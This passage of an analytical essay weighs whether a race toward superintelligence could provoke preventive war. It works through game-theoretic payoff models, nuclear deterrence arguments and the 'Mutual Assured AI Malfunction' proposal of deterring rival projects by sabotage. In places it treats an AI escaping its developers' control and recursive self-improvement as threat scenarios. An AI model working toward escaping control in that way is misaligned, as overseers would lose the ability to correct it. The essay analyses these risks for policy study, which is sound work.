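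The later version keeps both findings but changes some of the wording. The working paper compared the likelihood of "preventive war" in the two cases, while the new abstract compares "preventive attacks" and describes pressures for "preventive military action" instead of war risks. These terms are broader, since a state could sabotage or bomb a laboratory without starting a war. The judgement of low probability still refers to war, so it does not mean that limited attacks are equally unlikely.

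"Low" is a judgement based on scenarios, not a measured frequency, and it would change if leaders' beliefs changed. Clark argues that people who advise governments may give leaders a reason to attack by convincing them that AGI will transform the world. He thinks the risk depends largely on how quickly AI spreads through economies and armies, because slow diffusion would let a trailing state believe it could still catch up.

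China's leaders might not want to attack even if they expected the United States to reach AGI first. Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, suggests that they might choose to be fast followers, letting American companies develop the technology first and then trying to make better use of it. Destroying the laboratories would be counterproductive because they would want to steal the research. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. In either case, they would expect a much smaller shift in power than the argument for war assumes.

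History offers some evidence that a declining state is more likely to attack when it expects few losses. Lee's *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* compares twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945, some of which led to war. In a large majority of cases, the declining state's military strategy correctly predicted the outcome. War was likely if the state planned a war of manoeuvre, which aims at quick victory through rapid movement, but not if it expected a slow war of attrition. If the pattern holds for AI, a plan to cripple a rival's data centres in one night would be more dangerous than a plan for a long war, because the state falling behind would expect fewer losses from a preventive attack. But twelve cases are few, and none involved a nuclear-armed opponent.

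### Ways to make the promise credible

The leading state could try to solve the commitment problem by sharing the benefits of superintelligence. In the first row of the table, the trailing state fights because peace would leave it with none of the future value. If it could count on about 22 per cent of that value, it would prefer peace. Mueller lists technology-sharing agreements among the positive incentives that could make an attack less attractive.

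A promise to share, however, has the same weakness as a promise not to attack, because the leading state could break either one once it is dominant. Wealth alone would not protect the trailing state either, because the leading state could take it back. To be safe, the trailing state would need something that preserved its power, such as its own copy of the AI and enough computers to run it. But handing these over would end the leading state's monopoly, which may have been its reason for racing. It would also put a dangerous technology in more hands.

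Another proposal is for developers to train the AI to refuse any order to subdue another country. If this worked and rivals could confirm it, they would have much less to fear. But they would need to know that the system had no hidden exceptions, that nobody would retrain it later, and that no unrestricted copy existed elsewhere. Proving this to them might also reveal how to build the system.

Better lie detection, perhaps with AI's help, could in principle reveal whether leaders meant to keep an agreement. But a leader who sincerely promises restraint today may later lose office or become frightened in a crisis. Each government would also have to trust a test that its rival might have tampered with.

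Katzke and Futerman would rather have states agree not to build superintelligence. They argue that no promise could be strong enough when a state's survival is at stake, so each side has to be able to check what the other is doing. They think imperfect checks would be enough, because they see the race as a trust dilemma, where each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

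In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If their table is read in the way that fits their text, a state that races alone gets 2 and the one that holds back gets 0. If *q* is the chance that the rival is holding back, the expected payoff is 10*q* for holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) for racing. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. A fairly unreliable inspection system could provide that much confidence.

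The result depends on the low payoff to racing alone. Katzke and Futerman justify this low payoff by the danger that a race would lead to war, to an AI that escaped control, or to the collapse of democracy at home. If leaders thought they could avoid these dangers and put the value of winning at 12 instead of 2, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and no degree of trust would make restraint the better choice. RAND has modelled the decision to accelerate AGI as a choice between the advantage of being first and the risks of moving fast, and according to its newsletter, the race could turn out to be a prisoner's dilemma. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a model of the race to include shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

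Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows how fragile restraint could be. American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that, if they hold back, China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate them. A government concerned only with its survival would go ahead, despite the danger to everyone. To prevent this, an agreement has to convince each side that the other is unlikely to build one in secret.

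Experts disagree about whether inspections could do that. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and states could keep it separate from ordinary uses of AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubts that outside observation alone could tell civilian from military computing, or permitted work from forbidden work. He suggests accounting for most of the world's advanced chips and how their owners use them, so that little computing power remains unexplained. In the same collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think the problem is deeper, because military and civilian AI are often identical and closely mixed, so inspectors would have to see a state's military and economic secrets. States may refuse to allow this even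 if they want the agreement.

The disagreement is partly about what an agreement would cover. Vaynman and Volpe write about AI in general, and Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control covering all AI would probably fail. Katzke and Futerman's case for a narrower ban is strongest while only the largest data centres could produce superintelligence. They acknowledge that it would weaken if developers learned to train such systems on many scattered computers, or with far less computing power.

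Brundage would add penalties for states that broke the rules, beginning with the loss of advanced chips and ending, in extreme cases, with the threat of military action by a coalition. He distinguishes this from a preventive strike because the coalition would be responding to a state that had broken a known standard. A state that already had a decisive advantage could ignore such threats, so the coalition would have to act before its project succeeded.

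Some proposals aim to make an attack less useful instead of making promises more believable. The later RAND study recommends dispersed, hardened and duplicated data centres, so that a few strikes could not halt AGI development. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes resilience along with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to states threatening to attack one another's projects. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) combine resilience with ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not require the United States to win the race or slow it down.

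Stronger defences lower the chance that an attack will work, but they leave the trailing state just as afraid of what will happen if it does nothing. Mueller notes that defences are expensive, that the owner has to pay for them in advance, and that an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Building them over several years could also give the trailing state a reason to strike before they were finished. Dispersed sites would be harder for missiles to hit, but also harder for inspectors to find, which could make a verified ban more difficult.

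## The case that nuclear deterrence would still prevent the war

Nuclear retaliation would be the worst outcome for any state that attacked first. Some writers expect that danger to remain despite AI, so that even a state far ahead of its rivals would lose by attacking a nuclear power. Others think superintelligence would change the payoffs so much that Cold War logic would no longer apply.

### Two games

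Suppose two nuclear states must each choose whether to attack or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one state's payoffs in two situations, on an invented scale where peace is worth 0.

| Outcome | Retaliation survives | A first strike disarms |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only this state strikes | −90 | +10 |
| Only the other side strikes | −100 | −100 |
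| Both strike | −95 | −50 |

When both states can still retaliate after being attacked, they live under mutually assured destruction. A state that strikes alone destroys part of the enemy's arsenal, but the surviving weapons do almost as much damage as a full attack. Holding back is far better for a state if the other side will also hold back (0 against −90), while attacking is slightly better if the other side will attack (−95 against −100). Game theorists call this kind of trust dilemma a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other.

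A government here could think an attack quite likely and still do better to wait. If *r* is the chance that the other side will attack, striking is worth −90(1 − *r*) − 95*r* and waiting is worth −100*r*. Striking is better only if *r* is above 90/95, or about 95 per cent.

When a first strike disarms the victim, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a state gets 10 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If its rival attacks, it gets −50 by attacking and −100 by holding back. Attacking is better in both cases, so a state would attack even if it were certain that its rival never would. Both states reason this way and end up with −50, though each could have had 0 if neither had attacked.

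Leaders would not know in advance whether a strike would disarm their rival. If a failed strike has a payoff of −90, the leading state's decision rule favours attacking a peaceful rival only when the chance of success is above 90 per cent.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Two states that both prefer peace can still go to war because each fears the other will attack first, a danger Schelling called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack." In his example, a householder goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both may prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Each also knows that the other is thinking the same thing, which makes both more likely to shoot.

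Whether fear of an attack leads a state to strike first depends on how much it gains by going first. Let *a* be the loss from striking a rival that would have held back, and *b* the harm avoided by striking when the rival attacks too. The state strikes if it thinks the probability of an attack is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). Under mutually assured destruction, *a* is 90 and *b* is only 5, so the state strikes only if it thinks an attack is more than about 95% likely.

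Now suppose that better sensors let a first strike destroy most of the enemy's missiles. A state might then lose 20 if it alone strikes, 60 if both strike, and still 100 if it is hit without striking. Both sides would still prefer peace to a successful attack, but the threshold has fallen to 20/60, or one third. A false alarm that made a government 40 per cent sure of an attack would be enough to make it strike. A rival that knew about the alarm would expect this and have a reason to strike first.

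*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, uses milder payoffs for a nuclear standoff: 0 for peace, −2 for striking alone, −4 if both strike and −5 for the victim of a lone attack. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice as long as the chance that the other side strikes is below two thirds. If retaliatory forces were perfectly secure, according to the post, striking first would not reduce the damage a side suffered, and restraint would be best whatever the other side did. But the post calls it doubtful that any real force is that secure.

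If AI made nuclear forces easier to find but not reliably easy to destroy, it could make a crisis more dangerous while still giving no one a reason to attack in peacetime. Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, partly because he sees few circumstances in which its political and military benefits would seem worth the risk. To reduce the danger in a crisis, he proposes making retaliatory forces more secure, which would again raise the threshold for attacking. He warns that the arms racing needed to do this could create its own dangers.

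### The view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

The Lowy Institute's article argues that AGI turns the nuclear stalemate into a race. The winner's monopoly might last almost forever and would be fatal for the loser, so each side has to launch its system first, even if the system is unfinished and unsafe. The article calls this situation a "suicide region", a term from Tan's model of the race.

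In the model, one state deploys AGI first and the other follows. The AI is safe with probability π. If it is safe, it is worth *V* in total, of which the follower gets a share *S*. If it is not, both states suffer a disaster that costs each of them *D*. Deployment costs the leader *I*. The payoffs are

leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The disaster term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2*S*)π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

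Suppose the AI has an even chance of being safe. The leader bears a cost of 10 and wins a prize of 100 if the AI is safe, while the follower wins nothing. If the AI is unsafe, both lose 1,000. The leader can then expect −460 and the follower −500. If each would lose 10,000 in a disaster instead, they can expect −4,960 and −5,000, so leading is still better by 40. With a loss of 1,000, a state would rather lead than follow if the prize were worth more than 20, but it would expect to gain from deployment only if the prize were worth more than 1,020. The suicide region is the range between those values, where states deploy a system that they expect to leave them worse off.

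The prospect of a larger disaster can even make states race harder. Tan considers a government that believes it is more careful than its rival. If it thinks its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 per cent chance, a disaster that would do 1,000 units of harm adds 100 units to the advantage of deploying first. A disaster that would do 10,000 units of harm adds 1,000. If each government thinks it is the more careful one, both race, though at least one must be wrong.

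Much of this follows from the model leaving out the possibility that both states hold back. The follower can expect −500 only because its rival deploys anyway. If both could hold back and keep the present peace, worth 0, neither would prefer −460. Tan acknowledges that the model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. The model's explanation of why a state might not stop alone therefore doesn't show that two states would refuse to stop together.

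The result depends just as much on the assumption about the prize. Tan sets the follower's share close to zero because AGI is supposed to give its first owner complete domination, and concludes that "there is no credible threat of a second strike". This assumes that the ability to strike back would not survive, which is the point the two sides dispute. In *The Suicide Region*, an earlier draft of the same paper, Tan (2025) shows that the region disappears if the states share the prize equally. In the example above, the incentive to deploy first disappears once the follower is assured of 40 per cent of the prize.

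The payoffs also fit poorly with the story that the loser of the race loses its sovereignty. A follower that gets no share of a safe AI receives 0, the same payoff that Tan gives a state living in peace in his nuclear comparison, so losing sovereignty does no harm in the model. A large negative payoff for that loss would strengthen the case for racing, but it would also make it more important to ask whether the loser really would lose its sovereignty.

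### What the RAND models add

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a more neutral model. Two countries each choose a careful "baseline" approach or an accelerated one. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful one's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, *c*.

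With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 25 per cent, the average payoffs are:

| Choices | Payoffs if *c* = 10 | Payoffs if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for it, 30 for the other | 50 for it, 10 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When the shared cost *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both were careful. The race is a prisoner's dilemma like this whenever *c* is below (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 20 here. Above that value, for example at 30, a country does best to be careful if its rival is careful. The race then has two stable outcomes, as in the stag hunt, and the problem is to reach the better one.

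Tan's cancellation also appears here when the rival accelerates. The country then loses *c* whatever it does, so it gains 20 by accelerating too, however large *c* is. The two models differ on whether a country can realistically expect its rival to hold back. Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on information-sharing and verification because they think these could make that expectation realistic.

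The race in their model can come out either way, whereas Tan's result follows from how the prize is defined. They assume that *B* is positive because the country that comes second can adopt the technology later. If coming second meant conquest, worth −100, the critical value of *c* would rise from 20 to 50, and the countries would need a greater fear of disaster before restraint became stable. The model cannot be used to determine which value of *B* is right. It also includes conflict between great powers in *c*, so the danger of war is a reason not to race, and neither country has the option of attacking the other.

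Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, where AGI could arrive in any round and AI brings smaller benefits in the meantime. They find different conditions for restraint if each country sticks to one approach until AGI arrives and the shared cost is 10. When AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as careful work yields at least 1.1 more per round than racing ahead alone. When the chance is 50 per cent, careful work has to yield at least 10 more. Restraint is therefore harder for both countries to sustain when AGI seems closer.

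Root is more pessimistic about the years before AGI. He starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most growth but each side sabotages the other. This mutual sabotage follows from the choice of game, since a prisoner's dilemma has only one stable outcome. He then adds sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and the chance of preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition less stable. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find conditions under which repeated play sustains restraint. In both analyses, large enough shared dangers can make cooperation possible.

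The LessWrong post reaches a similar conclusion while accepting that the winner takes everything. It assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, and that the loser loses as much as the winner gains. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the harm if the winner loses control of its AI, and *q* the chance that this happens. Building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, against 0 if neither side builds. A state therefore prefers a joint pause to building alone when *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). If *D* is nine times *W*, the threshold is 10 per cent. The threshold does not depend on how badly the loser would fare. A state still does better by building if it expects its rival to build, so a pause would require each side to be able to check that the other had stopped.

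*Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* also allows for the harm from a race to exceed the benefit of winning it, and calculates how great that harm must be before a moratorium is in each state's own interest. A winner-takes-all prize therefore makes the race a prisoner's dilemma only if the danger of the winner losing control of the AI is also small, or leaders believe it is.

### From the race to a war

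States can be driven to race for a technology without having any reason to attack each other, as the nuclear arms race shows. In the LessWrong post's example, building nuclear weapons lowers a state's payoff by 1, and being the only side with them lets it take 2 from the other. A state therefore gains 1 if it builds alone, loses 1 if both build, and loses 2 if only the other builds. Building is better whatever the other side does, but both end up worse off than if neither had built, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Once both have the weapons, the decision whether to use them is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by holding back as long as the other does. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads and never fired them at each other.

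The commentator Hunter Ash, whom the post quotes, replies that a state can build a nuclear weapon and leave it in its silo, but building AGI is the same as using it. Ash argues that if a rival secretly builds an AGI that works as intended, the race is over before anyone can respond.

A race to build superintelligence would be winner-takes-all if the winner's system could disable every rival's nuclear forces almost as soon as it was switched on. If it could not, the losing state would still have its missile submarines, and the winner would risk nuclear retaliation if it attacked. Models of the race do not settle which of these would happen, because most of them assume an outcome when they set the loser's payoff.

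### Fearon's account of the nuclear revolution

Fearon rejects the premise that winning the AI race would let a state conquer a nuclear power. Before 1945, a state's safety from invasion depended on the size of its forces, the economy that paid for them and its allies. He argues that a state with a secure nuclear arsenal no longer needs to match its rivals in any of these, because it can destroy an invader's cities even while the invader's army is winning.

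North Korea is his main example. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7 per cent of the United States' and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. He argues that without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, it would be almost helpless against a determined great power, but its nuclear weapons let it deter an invasion by itself. The United States has thousands more warheads, but neither these nor enormous economic growth from AGI would make an invasion safer as long as some of North Korea's warheads would survive.

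The example supports Fearon's argument but does not prove it. North Korea did not test a nuclear weapon until 2006. By then it had survived for more than fifty years after the Korean War, with China as an ally and its artillery in range of Seoul. Fearon notes that Seoul is also dangerously exposed to conventional missiles. It is hard to know how much of the regime's safety today comes from its nuclear weapons, but a much richer and better-armed opponent has not found a way to remove those weapons.

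Nuclear powers can still fight each other, and Fearon expects the danger to grow with the importance of the dispute. He compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger and more skilful side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or even using a few nuclear weapons. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as its military strength.

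Suppose the leading state wants something it values at 20, and either side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The leading state should be willing to run a risk of war of up to about 2 per cent. If it is trying to overthrow its rival's government, and that government values its survival at 500, the rival should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent before giving in. Even with much better drones, the leading state should therefore be willing to risk less than its rival.

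By the same calculation, the leading state has the advantage when it demands less. If the rival would lose only 5 by conceding, it should accept no more than a 0.5 per cent risk of nuclear war to avoid that loss, so it should give way. A hundred such concessions would be as bad for the rival as losing its government. The leading state could therefore achieve with a series of small demands what it could not achieve with a single ultimatum, unless the rival saw where the demands were leading.

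Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state fight non-nuclear opponents, or take territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. He compares this to Azerbaijan's use of drones in its conquest of Nagorno-Karabakh. China might use AI-assisted targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he expects better targeting to favour defenders on the whole, because attackers have to cross open ground. He also thinks a state might be less confident about starting any complicated operation if it feared hidden intrusions in its computer networks. An AI that could remove all such intrusions from its own side's systems while disabling the enemy's systems would be an exception, at least for a time.

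Fearon also expects the leading state to have limited power to coerce a nuclear rival. Despite its advantage over North Korea, the United States has not persuaded the country's leaders to give up their weapons programme. AGI might create new ways to harm people in another country from a distance, but nuclear powers can already do this to one another, and a threatened state could respond by raising the risk of nuclear war. Fearon therefore sees little reason for a panicked race or a preventive attack. He is more worried that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons.

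### How much retaliation has to survive

In Fearon's argument, deterrence can hold even if a country loses most of its arsenal, because the ability to destroy a few cities is enough to make invading it extremely dangerous. But the attacker must believe that some weapons would reach their targets. Fearon says AGI could undo this deterrence only through a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he considers both unlikely because so many untested steps would have to go right. If he is wrong about that, his conclusions about conquest and coercion no longer follow.

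Imperfect defences could still change which state backs down in a crisis. If a shield reduced the harm that a nuclear war would do to the leading state from 1,000 to 100, that state could accept a risk of war of about 17 per cent to gain something worth 20 to it. If the same thing were worth 100 to its rival, the rival would accept a risk of only 10 per cent to keep it, so the leading state would win a contest it would have lost without the shield. It would still lose a contest over the rival government's survival. A partial advantage could therefore give the leading state considerable influence without making conquest safe.

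An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point also argues that deterrence would survive, though in a less stable form. AI would speed up the old contest between hiding nuclear forces and finding them, the article says, and could help the hiders just as much. For example, underwater drones could imitate the behaviour of a missile submarine. Any decisive lead might be brief and hard to recognise while it lasted. This uncertainty might discourage a first strike, but could also lead to arms races and more aggressive spying.

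"Dead hand" systems could also keep retaliation possible. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system designed to pass on the authority to launch if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. But these systems increase the danger that a false warning or a technical fault will start a war.

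A secure arsenal may not reassure a state that expects to lose it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage warns that a government might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. In the game at the start, a state that attacks while retaliation survives gets −90, and the victim of a disarming strike gets −100. A state should attack now only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that its rival will later launch a disarming strike. If it expects the rival to make demands instead, and submitting would give it −50, it should wait. It also has less reason to attack if it can hide its forces better before the rival's AI is ready.

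## The case that threats of sabotage would prevent the war

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI project before it produces superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They are less confident than some writers that nuclear deterrence would still hold after a rival had built superintelligence. If the threat of sabotage works, no state gains a decisive advantage that it could use in a war, and none falls so far behind that its leaders feel they have to fight.

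### Why a bid for dominance would invite sabotage

Other states have a reason to stop a superintelligence project whether they expect it to succeed or to go wrong. Rivals fear domination if its owner keeps control of the AI, and even allies would be in danger if the owner lost control.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) single out "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers, as an especially dangerous step. It could set off an intelligence explosion, with few people in a position to notice if something went wrong.

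Proponents think sabotage is feasible because advanced AI is easy to find and hard to protect. Developers train it in data centres that cost billions of dollars and are difficult to put underground because they give off so much heat. Security at most laboratories is lax. The best chips also come from a fragile supply chain, which a powerful state could block for months or years.

The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe actions. A state would begin with espionage, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil a rival's training runs. If these failed, it could damage the rival's data centres or their power supply, and finally hit them with missiles. Each step is supposed to show the rival how seriously other states take its project, while the rival still has time to stop.

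Hendrycks and his co-authors expect this situation to arise by itself, but not to stay safe by itself. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, groups the measures they propose under four headings:

- Rivals would talk to each other and verify what the other side is doing.
- Each would develop reliable methods of sabotage.
- They would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
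- Each would be able to observe the other's projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should not protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation. They hope MAIM would last for some years, until states could move to an arrangement with better verification.

Katzke and Futerman fear that a limited attack on data centres could start a war, but MAIM relies on the threat of the same attack to keep the peace. Its success depends largely on whether the threat alone is enough, and on what happens if a state has to carry it out.

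### The prediction and the recommendation

Oscar Delaney, writing for IAPS, separates two claims that go under the name MAIM. The descriptive claim is that states will block each other's bids for superintelligence with threats or attacks. The normative claim is that this is the safest likely path, so people should try to bring it about. Someone could accept the prediction but think it terrible news, or like the idea but doubt that any government would act on it.

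Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. He gives this about a 70 per cent chance.
2. If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. If both of these hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

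These are one analyst's estimates, and they multiply to about 25 per cent. Adding ten percentage points to each estimate raises the result to 39 per cent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15 per cent.

The same figures also imply a 42 per cent chance that China attacks (0.7 × 0.6) and a 17 per cent chance that it attacks and the United States does not back down. Sabotage would therefore fail to settle the matter in two out of every five cases where China tries it. In those cases the Americans might move their AI work to better-protected sites, but they might also retaliate.

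The original paper presents MAIM as the default. The same team's article in TIME says more cautiously that they "expect it will become the default regime". The weaker claim fits the evidence better. Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, reports in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to expect a sudden decisive defeat. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay ahead, and most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that states already spy on each other's technology companies and prepare cyberattacks, but states would do that without any theory of superintelligence.

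Beliefs could change quickly once officials thought the technology was close. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants considered what the United States should do if China reached AGI first. Their willingness to take seriously options that might destabilise relations with China depended on what they thought the first state to reach AGI would gain. That supports the logic of Delaney's second step, although people in an exercise do not face retaliation.

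Whether MAIM is desirable is a separate question. Delaney compares a future in which sabotage escalates to nuclear war, one in which the two countries agree to slow down, and one in which the United States races ahead alone. A reader who thinks AI would probably escape control without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, but a reader who expects AI to be easy to control, or a nuclear war to be very likely, would not.

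### How MAIM differs from mutually assured destruction

The name invites a comparison with nuclear deterrence, but the two work differently.

| | Mutually assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | The attacker's cities and society | An AI project and the facilities behind it |
| When it acts | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival finishes its AI |
| What triggers action | Incoming missiles or explosions | A judgement about the rival's research |
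| Whether it can act again | Hardly, after a full exchange | Yes, and it may have to if the rival rebuilds |
| Who can retaliate | The victim of the first strike, if its weapons survive | The state whose project is hit, which keeps its army and nuclear weapons |

Under mutually assured destruction, a government that does nothing is safe as long as the other side does nothing too, but under MAIM it has to keep watching the other side and may have to attack first. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike.

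Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the structures differ but think critics exaggerate the importance of this. They say MAIM resembles the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme more than it resembles Cold War deterrence. It requires no retaliation, because the sabotage comes before any attack, and it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

The comparison with Iran helps explain MAIM but is not reassuring about a contest between great powers, because Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China both have them, so either could respond to sabotage by escalating, as Fearon expects a nuclear power to do whenever it cares enough about the outcome.

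Anonymous sabotage also fits poorly with the escalation ladder. If engineers cannot tell whether a training run failed because of a Chinese attack or a software fault, the failure delays the project but does not warn Washington that China is angry or that worse will follow. To warn its victim, the saboteur has to reveal that it was responsible, which makes retaliation easier.

### Whether rivals can see a project in time

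A state must know about a dangerous project to sabotage it. Arnold thinks this requirement is MAIM's main weakness, and gives four reasons why observation might fail.

States would mostly watch computing power, chips and data centres, which are visible but may be poor guides to progress. A new algorithm or a better way of learning from data could matter as much without being visible to satellites. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built for much less than the leading American models cost. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them.

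Progress could also come too fast for intelligence agencies to interpret. Agencies might have to divide their effort among many laboratories, some with several sites. Finally, the espionage that MAIM depends on could cause a crisis, because an agent who can report on a rival's progress can usually steal its research too. Governments would have strong reasons to hide their progress and spread false information about it.

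Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress would be a serious mistake. China might buy many chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, and the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. Or the United States might miss a new design that gave China superintelligence first.

Even a good intelligence service would find it hard to tell whether a rival is making a bid for superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a bid is 5 per cent, and that the service raises the alarm in 90 per cent of cases where the bid is real and 10 per cent of cases where it is not. The chance of a correct alarm is then 4.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.9), and the chance of a false alarm is 9.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.1). Only about a third of alarms are correct, because harmless projects are so much more common than real bids.

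Whether a one-in-three chance justifies sabotage depends on the method. A state gains on average by acting when

probability of a real bid > cost of acting / (chance that it works × harm it would prevent).

Suppose a rival's superintelligence would do a state 100 units of harm. A cyberattack that does the attacker 1 unit of harm and works half the time is worth carrying out if the probability that the rival will otherwise build superintelligence is above 2 per cent. A missile strike that works 80 per cent of the time but does the attacker 50 units of expected harm, mostly because it could start a war, is worth carrying out only if that probability is above 62.5 per cent. If the probability is between those two figures, the cyberattack is justified but the missile strike is not.

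Without any intelligence, the state would put the probability at 5 per cent and launch the cyberattack. With the intelligence service, it attacks only after an alarm, which happens 14 per cent of the time. Better observation therefore prevents much needless sabotage, as MAIM's supporters hope. But if the service becomes right 99 per cent of the time in both kinds of case, about 84 per cent of alarms are correct, and an alarm is enough to justify the missile strike. Good intelligence makes false alarms rare, but it also makes leaders more willing to respond to an alarm with violence.

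Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack. That fear is a weaker reason to strike first here than it is between nuclear forces. Destroying a rival's data centre does not destroy the hackers and missiles that threaten one's own, so striking first offers little protection. A state might still be tempted to do it if it expected to lose its own project and did not want to be left behind.

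Projects may remain visible to rivals. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe expect private companies to keep leading AI development and to publicise their breakthroughs because they need customers and investors. In the same collection, Brundage argues that governments can already make informed estimates of how much computing power others have. But he adds that a country may operate data centres abroad, and that better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Knowing where the hardware is therefore gives only a rough idea of what a rival can do.

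Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to make governments willing to accept inspections, including checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Their reply fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it does not show that states could observe one another well enough for MAIM to work. The inspections would also have to start before the crisis, and Arnold notes that some of the proposed tools do not exist yet.

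### What would trigger an attack, and who would believe the threat

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued in an earlier RAND commentary that states have no obvious threshold for deciding when to strike. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recounts their fear of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence recursion provides a threshold, and that a threat can deter without being precise. US generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on American infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. If talks failed to clear up a misunderstanding about AI, the early steps on the escalation ladder would show where the limits were.

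The cyberattack example shows that a vague threat can deter an attack that everyone would recognise when it happened, such as one that took down a power grid. But AI research could pass from people to machines one task at a time, inside buildings that outsiders cannot enter, and there might be no clear moment when the change took place. IAPS compares this to "salami-slicing", because the United States could keep adding chips and enlarging its training runs in steps too small for any one of them to seem worth a war to China. Ambiguity might still make the United States cautious, but it would also leave China unsure whether it had waited too long.

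Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that recursion might take only days or weeks to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months or years. They would set an earlier red line, enforced by inspections, if those projections turned out to be wrong. An earlier line would give rivals more time, but governments would find it harder to accept because it would also cover more of the research that companies do for commercial reasons.

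The RAND commentary also doubted that the threat was believable, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that few places can support the most advanced work and that spies and hackers can easily reach them. These claims are partly about different tasks. Destroying a country's whole AI industry would require an enormous attack, but a single intruder might be enough to spoil one important training run. However, a project would recover faster from the smaller attack.

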